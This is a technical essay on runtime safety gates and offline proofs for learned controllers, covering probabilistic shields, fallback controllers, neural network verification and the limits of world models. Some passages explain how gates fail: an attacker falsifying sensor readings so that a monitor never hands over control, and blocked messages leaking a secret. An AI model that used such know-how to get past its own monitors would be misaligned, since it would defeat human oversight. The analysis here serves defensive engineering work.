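Some requirements apply to a set of runs as a whole, not to each run separately. Clarkson and Schneider call them *hyperproperties*. For example, a service contract may require the mean response time over all runs to stay below one second. A single slow run does not by itself break the contract, because faster runs may offset it.

Confidentiality works in the same way. *Noninterference* requires that removing every command given by users with access to secrets would not change what ordinary users observe. To check whether a run complies, one has to know what the system would have done without those commands.

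Clarkson and Schneider illustrate the consequences with a system that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, choosing freely among the three. The possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. Removing possible runs from a system can never break a safety property. But restricting this system so that it always outputs the secret bit only removes runs, and the system then reveals the secret.

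Gates work by removing runs, which can also cause leaks. Suppose a gate blocks every message that contains a confidential project name. An outsider could ask the agent to send possible names, one per message, and learn the right one from the message that never arrives.

Designers often settle for a stricter safety property. The ban on messages after reading a file prevents the program from sending the contents in a message, but it also blocks harmless messages. Schneider notes that monitors meant to prevent information flow actually enforce stricter rules of this kind.

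Equal treatment also involves more than one run. Suppose a loan program must give the same answer to two applicants whose files differ only in ethnicity. A gate that receives one rejection cannot determine whether the other applicant would have been accepted. It could run the program again on a copy of the file with the ethnicity changed, and refer the case to a person if the answers differ. This works for software that the gate can run twice without consequences, but it would not work for a vehicle that has only one chance to turn. It also requires access to the policy itself, beyond the action it proposes.

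*Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) surveys methods for proving and monitoring requirements that single runs cannot settle, among which it counts robustness. An offline proof can compare runs that never happen together. For requirements that a fixed number of runs can refute, Clarkson and Schneider show how to construct such a proof with the kind of induction used for ordinary safety properties.

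### Risk per action and risk per run

A limit on the probability of an accident is also a requirement on the whole set of runs. A single run, whether or not it ends in a crash, cannot prove that the probability is above or below 1 per cent. Some designers instead limit the probability of an accident for each action, which a gate can check more easily, but the two limits are very different over a run with many actions.

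If each of 100 independent steps carries a 1 per cent risk, the probability of at least one accident is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Ray derives the same formula for a gate that misses each violation with probability β. If the policy proposes H violations and the misses are independent, at least one gets through with probability 1 − (1 − β)ᴴ.

Dividing an overall risk limit by the number of steps gives a safe limit per step. To keep the total risk to at most 1 per cent over 100 steps, each step may carry at most 0.01 per cent. This works even if the risks are not independent, because the probability of at least one accident is never greater than the sum of the probabilities for each step. But the limit per step shrinks as runs get longer, so a gate may end up blocking almost every action.

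*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a gate can enforce the overall limit directly. A *Markov decision process* (MDP) is a world model that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. A common design, the δ-shield, blocks an action if its risk exceeds the lowest risk achievable from the current state by too much.

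This fails in one of their models, where the system passes through three stages. In each of the first two, the policy chooses between an action with no immediate risk and one with a 10 per cent risk of disaster. The last stage always carries a 10 per cent risk. Taking one risky action gives a total risk of 19 per cent, and taking both gives 27.1 per cent. A shield that lets an action at most double the lowest achievable risk would allow the risky action both times, which would break an overall limit of 20 per cent. To stay within the limit, the gate has to keep a record of whether the policy has already taken a risky action.

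### Why a gate cannot allow every policy within the limit

If the acceptable risk is zero, a shield can make every policy safe without ever interfering with a safe one. Heck and colleagues prove that for any risk limit strictly between zero and one, there is a five-state model in which no shield, even one with memory, can do both.

Suppose a drone's total crash risk must not exceed 50 per cent, and the wind is equally likely to carry it into the left or the right street. In each street, the policy can choose a safe action or one that is certain to cause a crash. A policy that crashes in either street alone has a total risk of 50 per cent, which is within the limit, but a policy that crashes in both has a risk of 100 per cent.

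Suppose the drone is in the left street and the policy proposes the fatal action. If the gate blocks the action, it interferes with the policy that crashes only on the left, which is within the limit. If the gate allows the action, it has to block the fatal action in the right street, because otherwise it would allow the policy that crashes in both. But then it interferes with the policy that crashes only on the right. The gate cannot check what the policy would have done in the street the drone did not enter.

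An offline verifier avoids this problem because it can calculate what the policy would do in both streets. It can then accept either of the policies at 50 per cent and reject the third. In this case, a proof about the policy lets designers allow the policy more freedom than any gate could, but it doesn't add safety.

A gate can still guarantee the limit if it is willing to block some compliant policies. Heck and colleagues describe several designs:

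- A *pessimistic* shield calculates as if the policy did the worst possible thing wherever the current run did not go. It guarantees the limit, but in the experiments it was nearly as restrictive as a shield that accepts no avoidable risk.
- An *optimistic* shield calculates as if the policy did the safest possible thing elsewhere. It never interferes with a compliant policy, but it can exceed the limit.
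- A *saturated* shield guarantees the limit and allows so much that allowing any further policy would break the guarantee. In the example with two streets, it could reserve the entire 50 per cent for the left street and allow no risk in the right.

Heck and colleagues prove that saturated shields always exist, but not that they can always be computed in finite time. Their practical method starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions. It then adds choices from recorded runs, but only if the worst policy the enlarged shield allows still meets the limit. The method can also update the shield using runs the shield has just supervised, but only after a run ends, because changing the rules during a run can break the guarantee.

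In a model of a battery-powered device with a 1 per cent limit on the probability of failure, a policy trained without regard to safety failed 47.9 per cent of the time. A δ-shield allowed all the policy's actions, so that probability did not change. The shield built from recorded runs reduced it to 1 per cent while allowing 79.2 per cent of the actions. In one of the drone models, with a limit of 20 per cent, the same method allowed 65.6 per cent of the actions, while a shield that permitted only the safest actions allowed 20.7 per cent. These guarantees hold only if the MDP is complete and its probabilities are correct.

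### Gate, offline proof, both or neither

In the table, "yes" under offline proof means a proof could establish the requirement, although finding one may be impractical for a large network. The proof has to cover the policy together with any gate around it. Otherwise, a gate could block a confirmation that the policy has been proven to always send.

| Requirement | Can a gate enforce it? | Can an offline proof establish it? |
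|---|---|---|
| The vehicle never hits the obstacle | Yes, with a suitable fallback | Yes |
| Transfers to each recipient stay below a daily cap | Yes | Yes |
| The system delivers within three time units of each request | Only if a fallback can deliver in time | Yes |
| The agent eventually confirms every payment | No, if payments must go through at once | Yes |
| Outsiders learn nothing about a secret | Only through a stricter rule that also blocks harmless actions | Yes |
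| Applicants who differ only in ethnicity get the same answer | Only if the gate can run the policy again on altered files | Yes |
| The probability of a crash over the whole run stays below a limit | Yes, but the gate must block some compliant policies | Yes |
| An outside bank eventually answers every request | No | No, unless the world model guarantees an answer |
| No message contains personal information, with no formal definition of the term | No | No |

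## What must still be proved in advance: the fallback and the recoverable states

When a gate blocks an action, a fallback has to take control, and engineers must show in advance that it can keep the machine safe from that point. In the original Simplex architecture, they prove, without analyzing the policy, that the fallback keeps the system safe from every state in a certain set and that the switching rule hands over control before the system leaves that set.

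### The set the switching rule must not overestimate

Control theorists call the set of all recoverable states the *viability kernel*. A particular fallback usually covers only part of it. Phan and colleagues define the *recoverable region* of a fallback as the largest set of states with two properties:

- The set contains no forbidden state.
- If the fallback acts in any state in the set, the next state is also in the set.

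A system that starts in this region and follows the fallback therefore never leaves it. The gate refuses some safe actions if engineers underestimate the region, and may hand over control too late if they overestimate it.

A small mistake in the switching rule can cause a collision. For the vehicle on its track, the region contains every combination of speed v and distance D for which the stopping distance, v²/10, is less than D. Suppose the rule checks only whether the vehicle could stop from where it is now, and not whether it could still stop after the policy's next command, which lasts a tenth of a second. At 10 m/s and 10.5 m from the obstacle, the vehicle could stop in 10 m, so the rule lets the policy accelerate at 2 m/s². After that command, 9.49 m remain, but stopping takes 10.40 m. Even with full braking, the vehicle hits the obstacle at about 3 m/s.

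The vehicle's gate avoids this mistake by calculating the state that would follow the command. Phan and colleagues describe another way, which is to shrink the region by the furthest the state could move in one step.

Their rover illustrates what goes into such a proof. It travels at up to 0.8 m/s and brakes at 1.6 m/s², so it needs at most 20 cm to stop. The rule adds a safety distance of 20 cm and another centimetre for obstacles that stick out between the beams of neighbouring distance sensors, so at full speed the fallback must take over if an obstacle would come within 41 cm. The extra centimetre suits the round obstacles in the experiment, which were at least 25 cm in radius. A thin pole could stand undetected between two beams, and the proof would not cover that case.

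For more complicated machines, finding the region can be the hardest part. Mehmood and colleagues note that if the system's equations and limits are linear, engineers can obtain both a fallback and a switching rule by solving a standard optimisation problem. Nonlinear systems have no direct method, and this has kept the original Simplex architecture from being used more widely.

### Using a fallback that nobody has verified

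Black-Box Simplex avoids the proof about the fallback because the gate checks every escape plan by simulation before storing it. But a simulation can cover only a limited time, and the plan has to be safe forever. Engineers therefore still need a safe first plan and a mathematical argument that the system stays safe after any accepted plan ends.

The argument is trivial for a car parked at the roadside. For the F-16s, it rests on the rule that every pair of aircraft must have been moving apart for several seconds when the plan ends. Each aircraft must also have kept its bank angle below 15 degrees, and none may stall or otherwise leave the limits of the model. With fifteen aircraft, the gate checks 105 pairs.

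This rule covers any number of aircraft and any plan, but it guarantees lasting separation only if the aircraft then fly straight. An aircraft banked at 10 degrees is still turning, so a complete proof would also have to show that the autopilot levels it out before it turns back towards another aircraft.

Mehmood and colleagues also suggest a more general method from control theory. Engineers choose a steady condition, such as level flight at constant speed, and design a simple controller that holds it. They then prove that this controller brings the system back from every state in some surrounding region. An escape plan only has to reach that region, where the simple controller takes over. The proof therefore only has to cover the region, and the unverified planner finds the way there from outside it. If the simple controller were the only fallback, the gate would always have to keep the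 system inside the region, which may be small.

### Machines that can stop and machines that cannot

The proof is easiest for a slow robot. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) simulates an indoor robot that moves at most 6.3 cm per command. The robot has no momentum in the simulation, so it can turn on the spot at the next command instead of moving forward. Almost every state in which it is not touching anything is therefore recoverable, and a gate needs to check only one step ahead.

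An aircraft has to keep flying. Mehmood and colleagues suggest that a group of fixed-wing aircraft could fly in circles that do not intersect, to give people time to intervene. The full safety argument then depends on what those people can do. A drone could fly to the nearest emergency landing site, but the gate would have to establish that the drone can get there safely from wherever it is.

A medical device may have no safe stopping state. Phan and colleagues simulate an artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with type 1 diabetes and should keep their blood glucose between 4 and 11 mmol/L. Because the controller cannot take insulin back after an overdose, the most the fallback can do is switch off the pump. The gate therefore has to refuse any dose after which glucose would fall below 4 mmol/L even with the pump off.

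This protects the patient only from low glucose. The test for a recoverable state omits the upper glucose limit, and someone with type 1 diabetes cannot go without insulin indefinitely. A fallback that kept glucose within both limits would itself have to dose insulin correctly. Engineers would then have to verify a complete treatment controller, although it could be simpler than the policy.

A power grid is similar, because a blackout is one of the harms the controller should prevent. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* includes networks that predict settings for a grid. It tests whether their outputs respect limits on generators, lines and voltages, and whether the power flowing through each connection point balances. A gate could check one proposed setting by putting it into the equations. If the check failed, the gate would need another setting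 that meets the same demand, so it could not use a shutdown as the fallback.

### When the policy and the fallback fail together

An unverified fallback may have the same weaknesses as the policy. In the robot simulations by Mehmood and colleagues, the policy and the planner used the same kind of optimiser and the same formula for keeping robots apart, so if one fails in a crowded situation, the other may well fail too. In Black-Box Simplex, the policy then loses control, but the robots are not endangered because the gate has already checked the stored plan.

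Without advance proof that the fallback works, safety depends on how often the learned policy and the fallback fail at once. If each fails in 1 per cent of situations and the failures are independent, both fail in 0.01 per cent. If they learned from the same data and fail in the same situations, both fail in 1 per cent. A proof that the fallback works from every state in its region removes this concern, because it also covers situations missing from the training data.

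The rover's neural network, fallback and switching rule all use the same 32 distance sensors. If a faulty sensor reports an obstacle as further away than it is, all three use the wrong distance, and no proof about the fallback helps. A wrong world model has the same effect if both the fallback's proof and the gate rely on it.

### How hard it is to verify a neural network

The case for a gate depends partly on how hard it is to verify the network in advance. Many networks consist of *ReLU* units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Once it is fixed which units are on and which are off, the whole network is a linear formula that is easy to check. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ possible on-off patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

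Deciding whether some permitted input leads to a forbidden output is *NP-complete* for such networks, so no known method solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) proves that this holds even for networks with a single layer, and traces the difficulty to the ReLU units. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) repairs flaws in the earlier proofs. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) reports that the problem can be even harder for networks that use numbers with only a few bits, as networks on real hardware often do.

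A gate removes the verification difficulty that comes from the network, but not the difficulty that comes from the machine's own dynamics. According to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020), no algorithm can decide in every case whether a controlled system with nonlinear dynamics stays safe, whatever kind of controller it has. This limit also applies to a fallback. Verification tools therefore over-approximate the states the system can reach, and sometimes they give no answer.

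### What verifiers can handle in 2026

These results concern the worst case, and tools do much better on many practical problems. VNN-COMP 2026 included 186 questions about the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, which have about 13,000 parameters and five inputs each. Some of these questions originally took days or remained unsolved. In 2026, three tools answered all 186, with a limit of less than two minutes per question. They proved 139 properties and found violations of the other 47.

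The competition also includes much larger networks, but the properties to be verified are narrower. The largest network is an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Its specifications concern whether small changes to the pixels of a particular image can change the classification, which is much weaker than a guarantee for every image a camera might record. One benchmark covers the same kind of property for two vision transformers, which have only two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters.

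Another set of problems covers every state of a controlled system within fixed bounds, as a safety proof usually must. The networks in these problems have 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, and the systems have two to six state variables. Three tools solved all 12 problems, proving six properties and refuting six.

Verification can be slow even for networks trained to be easy to verify. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 questions about six such image classifiers, and it left 2,994 unanswered. For one classifier, it left 14 per cent unanswered.

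The verifiers themselves make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools in the main competition gave at least one wrong answer or failed to support a claimed violation with a valid example. The winner did so once. The organisers hope eventually to require each positive answer to come with a proof that a smaller program could check.

Proofs about a network and the machine it controls cover even smaller systems. In *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) applied four tools to 12 such problems. In one, a network with five layers of 20 neurons controls a car's speed. The car ahead slows down, and the tools have to show that the controlled car keeps a safe distance for five seconds. The controlled car's starting position may vary by one metre and its starting speed by 0.2 m/s. Sasaki and colleagues conclude that such tools still cannot handle very large networks.

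A gate for the same car could compare the gap between the cars with their stopping distances. The calculation would be the same whether the policy had a hundred neurons or a billion, and the result would cover the time until both cars had stopped.

The amount of computation a gate's check needs depends on the machine and the length of the plan. For seven robots with 28 state variables, Mehmood and colleagues calculated sets of possible future states, each described by a list of vectors. When only the starting positions and velocities were uncertain, 112 vectors were enough at every step. When disturbances could occur throughout, each step added 28 vectors, and after 12 steps there were 364. These sets were still quick to calculate, but nonlinear machines with many variables need much more computation.

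### Building a fallback by imitating the policy

Several designs combine an offline proof with a gate. In *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019) derived the fallback from the policy. Their method searches for a short program that imitates the trained network and is simple enough to verify. For a pendulum that has to stay upright, the program multiplies the angle by −12.05 and the angular velocity by −5.87, then adds the results.

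A solver then looks for a polynomial E that is positive in every forbidden state, zero or negative in every starting state, and never increases while the program is in control. The states where E is at most zero form a region that the program never leaves. If the solver finds no such polynomial, the method tries a smaller set of starting states and adds more programs until their regions cover all the original starting states. At runtime, the gate predicts the state that the network's command would lead to, and uses the program's command instead if that state is outside these regions.

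Zhu and colleagues tested 15 systems in 1,000 simulated runs each. The gate prevented every violation. In seven systems the network never failed and the gate never intervened. The pendulum's network failed 60 times without the gate, and the gate intervened only 65 times. An oscillator with 18 variables needed 93,703 interventions, just under 2 per cent of all steps, and the checks added 21 per cent to the running time. Finding and verifying the programs took between 41 seconds and about 20 minutes per system.

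Shi, He and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies*, replaced the polynomial with a test that takes less computation. Their gate for a quadcopter computes a verified linear controller's command and uses it whenever the policy's command differs from it by more than 0.59. On average, their gates added 2.2 times less running time, used 3.9 times less memory and intervened 1.5 times less often than those of the earlier method.

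In tests on eight systems, these gates corrected every unsafe command. But a proof about the linear controller does not by itself cover a machine that keeps following commands that differ from the controller's by up to 0.59, because small deviations in the same direction can add up. The proof also has to treat the difference between the two commands as a disturbance and show that the machine stays in its safe region under any sequence of such disturbances. Shi and colleagues chose the threshold with an optimiser that tries to avoid unnecessary interventions, not to meet this condition.

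### Learning the recoverable region

In *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026) start with a fixed fallback and train a small network to recognise the states from which the fallback works. A solver then checks over the whole state space that the network has the two properties in Phan and colleagues' definition. If the solver finds a violation, training continues. At runtime, the gate allows an action if the network classifies the next state as safe.

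This again requires verifying a neural network, but the designers can choose its size. They used two layers of 32 units, regardless of the policy's size. Training and proof together took about two to 33 minutes on average.

| System | State variables | Share of the fallback's safe states that the proof covers |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 97% |
| Unicycle | 3 | 95% |
| Model racing car | 4 | 62% |
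| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | 45% |
| Robot arm | 6 | 70% |

The gate treats the remaining states as unsafe, so for the pole on a cart it has to keep the system out of more than half the states from which the fallback would have succeeded.

In five simulated runs with the racing car, the ordinary controller hit an obstacle every time, and the fallback alone did so four times. With the gate, there were no collisions, although the gate intervened in 58 per cent of steps on average. The fallback could crash despite being verified because the proof covers only states inside the certified region and assumes that the free space on each side of the car stays constant, which is not true when there is an obstacle. When the car was outside the region, the system braked, and the proof does not cover this braking. The five runs without collisions are therefore evidence for the whole design, including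 the braking, more than for the proof.

### Gating only the part that offline verification leaves open

Corsi and colleagues split the policy itself into two parts. A large model processes camera images and instructions and passes a short list of numbers to a small network, which also receives the safety sensors' readings and chooses the action. In one version, the large model is SmolVLA, a ready-made model that turns images and language into robot commands.

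The small network has two layers of 32 units. Before deployment, a verifier looks for regions of the network's inputs in which it never chooses a forbidden action, whatever numbers the large model sends. In those regions, an error by the large model cannot make the small network act unsafely, so the robot follows the small network without further checks. The gate replaces unsafe actions everywhere else.

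| Task | Inputs certified | Time for the proof | Violations without the gate | Actions replaced by the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple 2D arena | 99.4% | 23 seconds | 0% | 0.09% |
| Indoor robot, custom model | 78.9% | 25 minutes | 1.3% | 0.12% |
| Indoor robot, SmolVLA | 91.2% | 45 minutes | 2.7% | 1.13% |
| Outdoor robot | 82.7% | 55 minutes | 1.6% | 0.74% |

With the gate, none of the simulated robots violated its specification. The SmolVLA version had a larger certified region than the custom indoor model, yet the gate replaced its actions about nine times as often. How often a gate intervenes depends on where the policy takes the robot, so it can't be predicted reliably from the size of the certified region.

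The guarantee is weaker than the word "certified" suggests. The verifier works by sampling, and its target is 99.99 per cent confidence that at most 0.5 per cent of the certified region is unsafe. If the indoor robot spent its time evenly across all possible inputs, the bound would allow violations in about 0.4 per cent of steps. But real robots spend most of their time in a small part of that space. If they visit some inputs 100 times as often as they would under an even spread, the bound rises to 39 per cent of steps.

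A gate that checked every action would not have this weakness, because it would also cover the unsafe 0.5 per cent. Skipping the check makes sense if the check is slow, but skipping a comparison of two distances saves little time.

Corsi and colleagues also tested a real indoor robot. Without the gate, it collided in 27.8 per cent of runs. With the gate, it had no collisions in 18 runs, and the gate was active in 7.8 per cent of steps. Eighteen runs without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 15 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

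### Has the proof burden disappeared?

If a gate can enforce a safety property, engineers no longer need to prove that the policy satisfies it, but they still need a proof about the recoverable states. How much work this saves depends mainly on the machine. If the machine can stop quickly and safely, the proof may be a formula for the stopping distance, which takes far less work than verifying the policy. Otherwise, most of the work that would have gone into verifying the policy goes into verifying the fallback.

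Even then, engineers have the advantage that they can choose a fallback that is easy to verify, since it does not have to perform well. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, the verified program for the pole on a cart took almost three times as long to settle as the network with its gate, but it was good enough as a fallback. Retraining the policy does not affect the proof, but changes to the machine can. A heavier load or weaker brakes may shrink the recoverable region, and engineers then have to redo the proof.

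## Dependence on the world model, the state estimate and the monitors that watch them

Engineers can redo a proof after the brakes weaken only if they know the brakes have weakened. Otherwise the gate keeps using the old braking figure.

Suppose wear has reduced the vehicle's braking from 5 m/s² to 4 m/s², but the gate still uses 5 in its calculations. The vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s, 11.5 m from the obstacle, and the policy proposes full acceleration. The gate allows it, as before, because it calculates that a tenth of a second later the vehicle will be travelling at 10.2 m/s and will need 10.40 m to stop, with 10.49 m left. When the policy then proposes to accelerate again, the gate blocks the action and the brakes come on. But at 4 m/s², the vehicle needs 10.2²/8, or 13.0 m, to stop. It hits the obstacle at √(10.2² − 2 × 4 × 10.49), which is about 4.5 m/s.

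The proof about the gate is correct, but it assumes that the vehicle brakes at 5 m/s², and this vehicle's brakes are weaker. Even if the gate had refused the first request, the vehicle would have hit the obstacle, though at only 2.8 m/s, because it needed 12.5 m to stop from 10 m/s and had only 11.5 m.

### The objection that proofs concern models

Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, bases a general objection to guaranteed safe AI on this gap, because proofs apply to rules and symbols rather than to machines in the physical world. His main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used a formal tool, PropCheck, to establish that the landing software would not fail because of bugs in its own code. They had proved nothing about the landing itself, or about what would happen if a transistor in the computer was defective.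 About half of all Mars missions have failed, and an analysis that Dickson cites attributes roughly 20 per cent of the risk to software, so a perfect proof about the code would leave the other 80 per cent.

Dickson adds that many of the worst threats are too complex to model. In 2022, researchers simulated a minimal cell of two billion atoms for 20 minutes of simulated time. Predicting exactly what a new virus would do to a person would require simulating about 36 trillion cells for years. Even with such a model, someone would have to measure the body's starting state. Dickson concludes that people will at best get guarantees about rough approximations of a system's behaviour over short periods.

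A commenter on the post objected that the actual proposals are narrower. For instance, Dalrymple and colleagues mention DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Showing that a machine will not make the sequences on a list does not require simulating a body.

### A model can be right without being exact

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts that every guarantee is about a model, but denies that the model has to predict exactly what will happen. A model that predicts a temperature below 50 degrees is correct whether the true value is 20 or 45. If the system is safe at every temperature below 50, the guarantee requires neither the exact temperature nor a complete measurement of the starting state.

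The vehicle's gate can use the same method. If it assumes only that the brakes deliver at least 4 m/s², its proof covers both the new brakes and the worn ones, but it has to refuse more actions. At 10 m/s it now allows full acceleration only if the obstacle is at least 14.0 m away, compared with 11.4 m before. To allow for ice, with braking of perhaps 1 m/s², it would need 53 m. If the model includes total brake failure, the gate can never let the vehicle start, because no distance is enough. Someone has to choose the weakest braking the gate should assume, and that choice depends on evidence about brakes and roads because a proof can't supply the number.

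Ammann's answer to the virus example has a similar drawback. To guarantee that a virus cannot infect people, one could model whether any pairing of its proteins with those on the surface of human cells could let it in. This requires modelling a patch of membrane about 100 nanometres in radius instead of a whole body. Ammann notes that the test would also reject some helpful gene therapies, since they have to enter cells too.

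The test also covers only one route to harm. Dickson mentions that someone could insert a sequence directly into a cell's DNA with the gene-editing tool CRISPR, and a sequence that passes the protein test could still be dangerous when used this way. Widening the range of a variable protects against a wrong value, but not against a variable that the model leaves out. The F-16 model has the same defect because it omits fuel, and no margin on speed or position can make up for an empty tank. Over-approximation therefore answers Dickson's objection only where engineers know all the ways an action could cause harm, know what can vary, and can bound it.

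Ammann draws a similar boundary, saying the approach suits fields with solid science and no dominant chaotic effects, such as electrical grids and supply chains. It suits chatbots poorly because language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest assuming that people may behave in several ways and requiring safety for all of them. This can again slow a car down, because if the model lets every pedestrian step into the road at any moment, the car has to crawl past every pavement.

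Commenters on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* debated whether physics could supply the missing models. Omohundro argued that the fundamental laws are known for all ordinary conditions, that engineers have formal models grounded in them, and that AI would soon prove theorems at the level of a human with a doctorate. But another commenter pointed out that engineers seldom derive their working models from fundamental physics. Instead, they use approximations that suit one application, fill in measured values, and overbuild to suppress the effects they cannot model. The figure of 5 m/s² is one of those measured values, and a better theorem prover can work out what follows from it but not whether it is still true.

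The same discussion gave an example from software. A program might send a series of harmless-looking requests that happens to trigger an unknown bug in a database server elsewhere on the internet. To rule this out, a checker would need a model of that server, including the bug.

### Whether an offline proof would do better

An offline proof about the policy also needs a world model, so the problem of weak brakes and Dickson's objections apply to it too. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that every way of making AI safe depends on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that using a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit.

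They also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans would show that accurate world models are possible. This reply is weaker because a guarantee needs a model that is accurate along every path the system might take, not just the one a dangerous plan follows.

A policy with an offline proof can be less exposed to a modelling error than an unproved policy behind a gate. Suppose engineers prove that a policy always brakes early enough to stop with a deceleration of 2.5 m/s². That policy will still stop in time if the brakes weaken to 4 m/s². A gate that intervenes only when it must lets a bad policy use up the whole margin, so any error in the braking figure matters. Planning can make this worse because optimisation can favour actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Safe World Models*.

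Engineers can give the gate the same margin by having it calculate with 2.5 m/s². It would then block full acceleration at 10 m/s within 21.8 m of the obstacle, even for a policy that would have braked hard and in time. The advantage of the offline proof is therefore that it shows the policy is cautious, so engineers can keep a margin without a gate that enforces it.

### Small errors over many steps

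If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, Dalrymple and colleagues' formula puts the probability of safety over n steps at no less than (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.0001 and n = 10,000, this lower bound is about 37 per cent. The vehicle receives ten commands a second, so 10,000 steps take less than 17 minutes. To guarantee a 99 per cent probability of safety over the same period, ε would have to be about one in a million.

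The formula holds if the probability of an error at each step is at most ε *given that there has been none so far*. If ε is only the overall probability of an error at each step, the chance of at least one error also depends on how errors at different steps are related. If no two errors ever occur on the same trip, the chance over 10,000 steps could be 10,000 × 0.0001, or 100 per cent, which would make the guarantee worthless. If errors always occur together, as when the brakes are either weak or sound for the whole trip, the chance is only 0.01 per cent.

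It is also unclear where the value of ε should come from. If errors were independent, about three million steps without an error would support a value of one in a million at 95 per cent confidence, and the vehicle would complete those steps in 83 hours. But if it never brakes hard in that time, those hours provide no evidence about its full braking strength.

### Shields built from uncertain data

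Engineers who learn a model from data can at least calculate how far off it may be. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) build a shield that accounts for this error. They simulate each action many times in each state and count where it leads. From the counts they calculate an interval for each transition probability in a Markov decision process. They then base the shield on the probabilities within these intervals that are worst for safety.

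Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that if the intervals contain the true probabilities, any policy that obeys the shield keeps the chance of a violation below the chosen limit. In the experiments they built the intervals so that all of them were correct with 95 per cent confidence. The data therefore had at most a 5 per cent chance of being misleading, which is not the same as 5 per cent of runs ending in an accident. If the data were misleading, the chance of a violation may exceed the limit for as long as the shield is in use.

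The shield also never blocks a policy that is safe for every probability in the intervals. This is compatible with the theorem of Heck and colleagues that no shield can both guarantee a risk limit and never block a compliant policy, because here the policy must specify how it divides its remaining risk among the possible next states, as well as its next action. In the example of the drone and the two streets, a policy that would crash only on the left has to assign all its risk to the left street before the wind determines which street the drone takes. This gives the shield information about the other street that an ordinary gate lacks.

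The guarantee holds only if the part of the world that matters for safety has a finite number of states and its probabilities haven't changed since the researchers collected the data. The researchers also need information that sampling can't provide, because no amount of sampling can prove that a transition is impossible. If an action leads to a certain state in none of 1,000 trials, a 95 per cent interval for the probability of that transition still reaches up to 0.37 per cent. The researchers therefore have to assume, on grounds other than the samples, either which transitions are possible or a minimum probability for every transition that exists.

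In tests on six small environments, including versions of Pacman, the robust shields met their safety limits. With too few samples, the intervals were sometimes so wide that no shield could meet the limit, and otherwise the shield was cautious and the policy earned less reward. With a shield that used the best estimate of each probability and ignored the uncertainty, the policy often earned good rewards but frequently missed the safety limit when data were scarce. Each evaluation covered only 15 runs, so the proof is stronger evidence for the robust shield than the measured rates are.

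### Errors in the measured state

Even with a perfect model, a gate can misjudge an action if its estimate of the current state is wrong. Wang and colleagues describe a robot that loses track of an obstacle hidden from its view. Its model then predicts a clear path, and by the time the obstacle reappears, the robot may not have room to stop.

If sensor errors have a known bound, the gate can check an action against every state the true state could be, given the reading. This fails when an attacker can falsify readings by any amount. In *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, Al-Eryani (2026) studies a mobile phone network in which a learned policy shifts traffic between cells and a gate has to prevent overload. Many of the gate's measurements come from customers' phones, so an attacker can send false measurements from their own phones.

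Suppose the vehicle has two distance sensors, one of which an attacker may control, and they report 14 m and 10 m. The gate cannot tell which is right. With a third sensor, the two correct readings agree, and the gate can discard the false one. If each sensor measures the distance directly, the gate needs 2q + 1 sensors to tolerate q false ones.

In the network, each channel reveals only part of the state, and the gate has to combine readings over time. Al-Eryani calls a system *2q-sparse observable* if any 2q channels can be removed and the rest still determine its state. If an attacker controls q channels, tolerating the removal of only q is not enough. Suppose q is 2, and a safe history and an unsafe one would produce different readings on only four channels. During the unsafe history, an attacker who controls two of the four can make those two look safe, and the gate cannot determine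 which pair is false.

Al-Eryani studies a gate that intervenes only after the state has left a fixed trigger region. If measurements are noise-free and the gate reacts without delay, it keeps the system safe against every attack on q channels if and only if the system is 2q-sparse observable. The proof of the "only if" part also assumes that the policy can steer the system in the direction that the attack hides. When the system is not 2q-sparse observable, more computation doesn't help the gate, because two different histories produce identical readings.

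In a simulation, an attacker controlled two channels in a network of six cells that could tolerate one false channel. One monitor used a single state that fitted the readings, and the attacker could choose which state it used. The load left the safe range at step 16 and reached a deviation of 52.9 (1 counts as overload), but the fallback never took over.

A gate can avoid this by considering every state that fits the readings and intervening if any of them is too close to the limit. With sensors reporting 14 m and 10 m, the vehicle's gate would use 10 m. In the same simulated attack, such a gate handed control to the fallback at step 13, and the deviation never exceeded 0.58. Al-Eryani proves that this method keeps the system safe without the observability condition, provided the attacker controls no more channels than the gate allows for and the noise is bounded. An attacker can still trigger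 the fallback at will. False readings can then hold up the system's progress without making it unsafe, at least if the fallback can stay in control for as long as necessary.

The gate also has to account for the age of its information, because it reconstructs the state from several past readings. When a version of the gate did not project the reconstructed state forward to the present, the deviation reached 18.5.

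Having trustworthy sensors helps more than having many. With three counters that phones cannot falsify inside the base stations, the gate could determine the state from those counters alone, even if all six phone-based channels were false. With two such counters, it tolerated one false channel. These calculations also depend on the world model, which determines which histories fit the readings. When Al-Eryani fitted the model to data, an error of a fraction of a per cent could change the calculated number of false channels the gate can tolerate by a factor of three.

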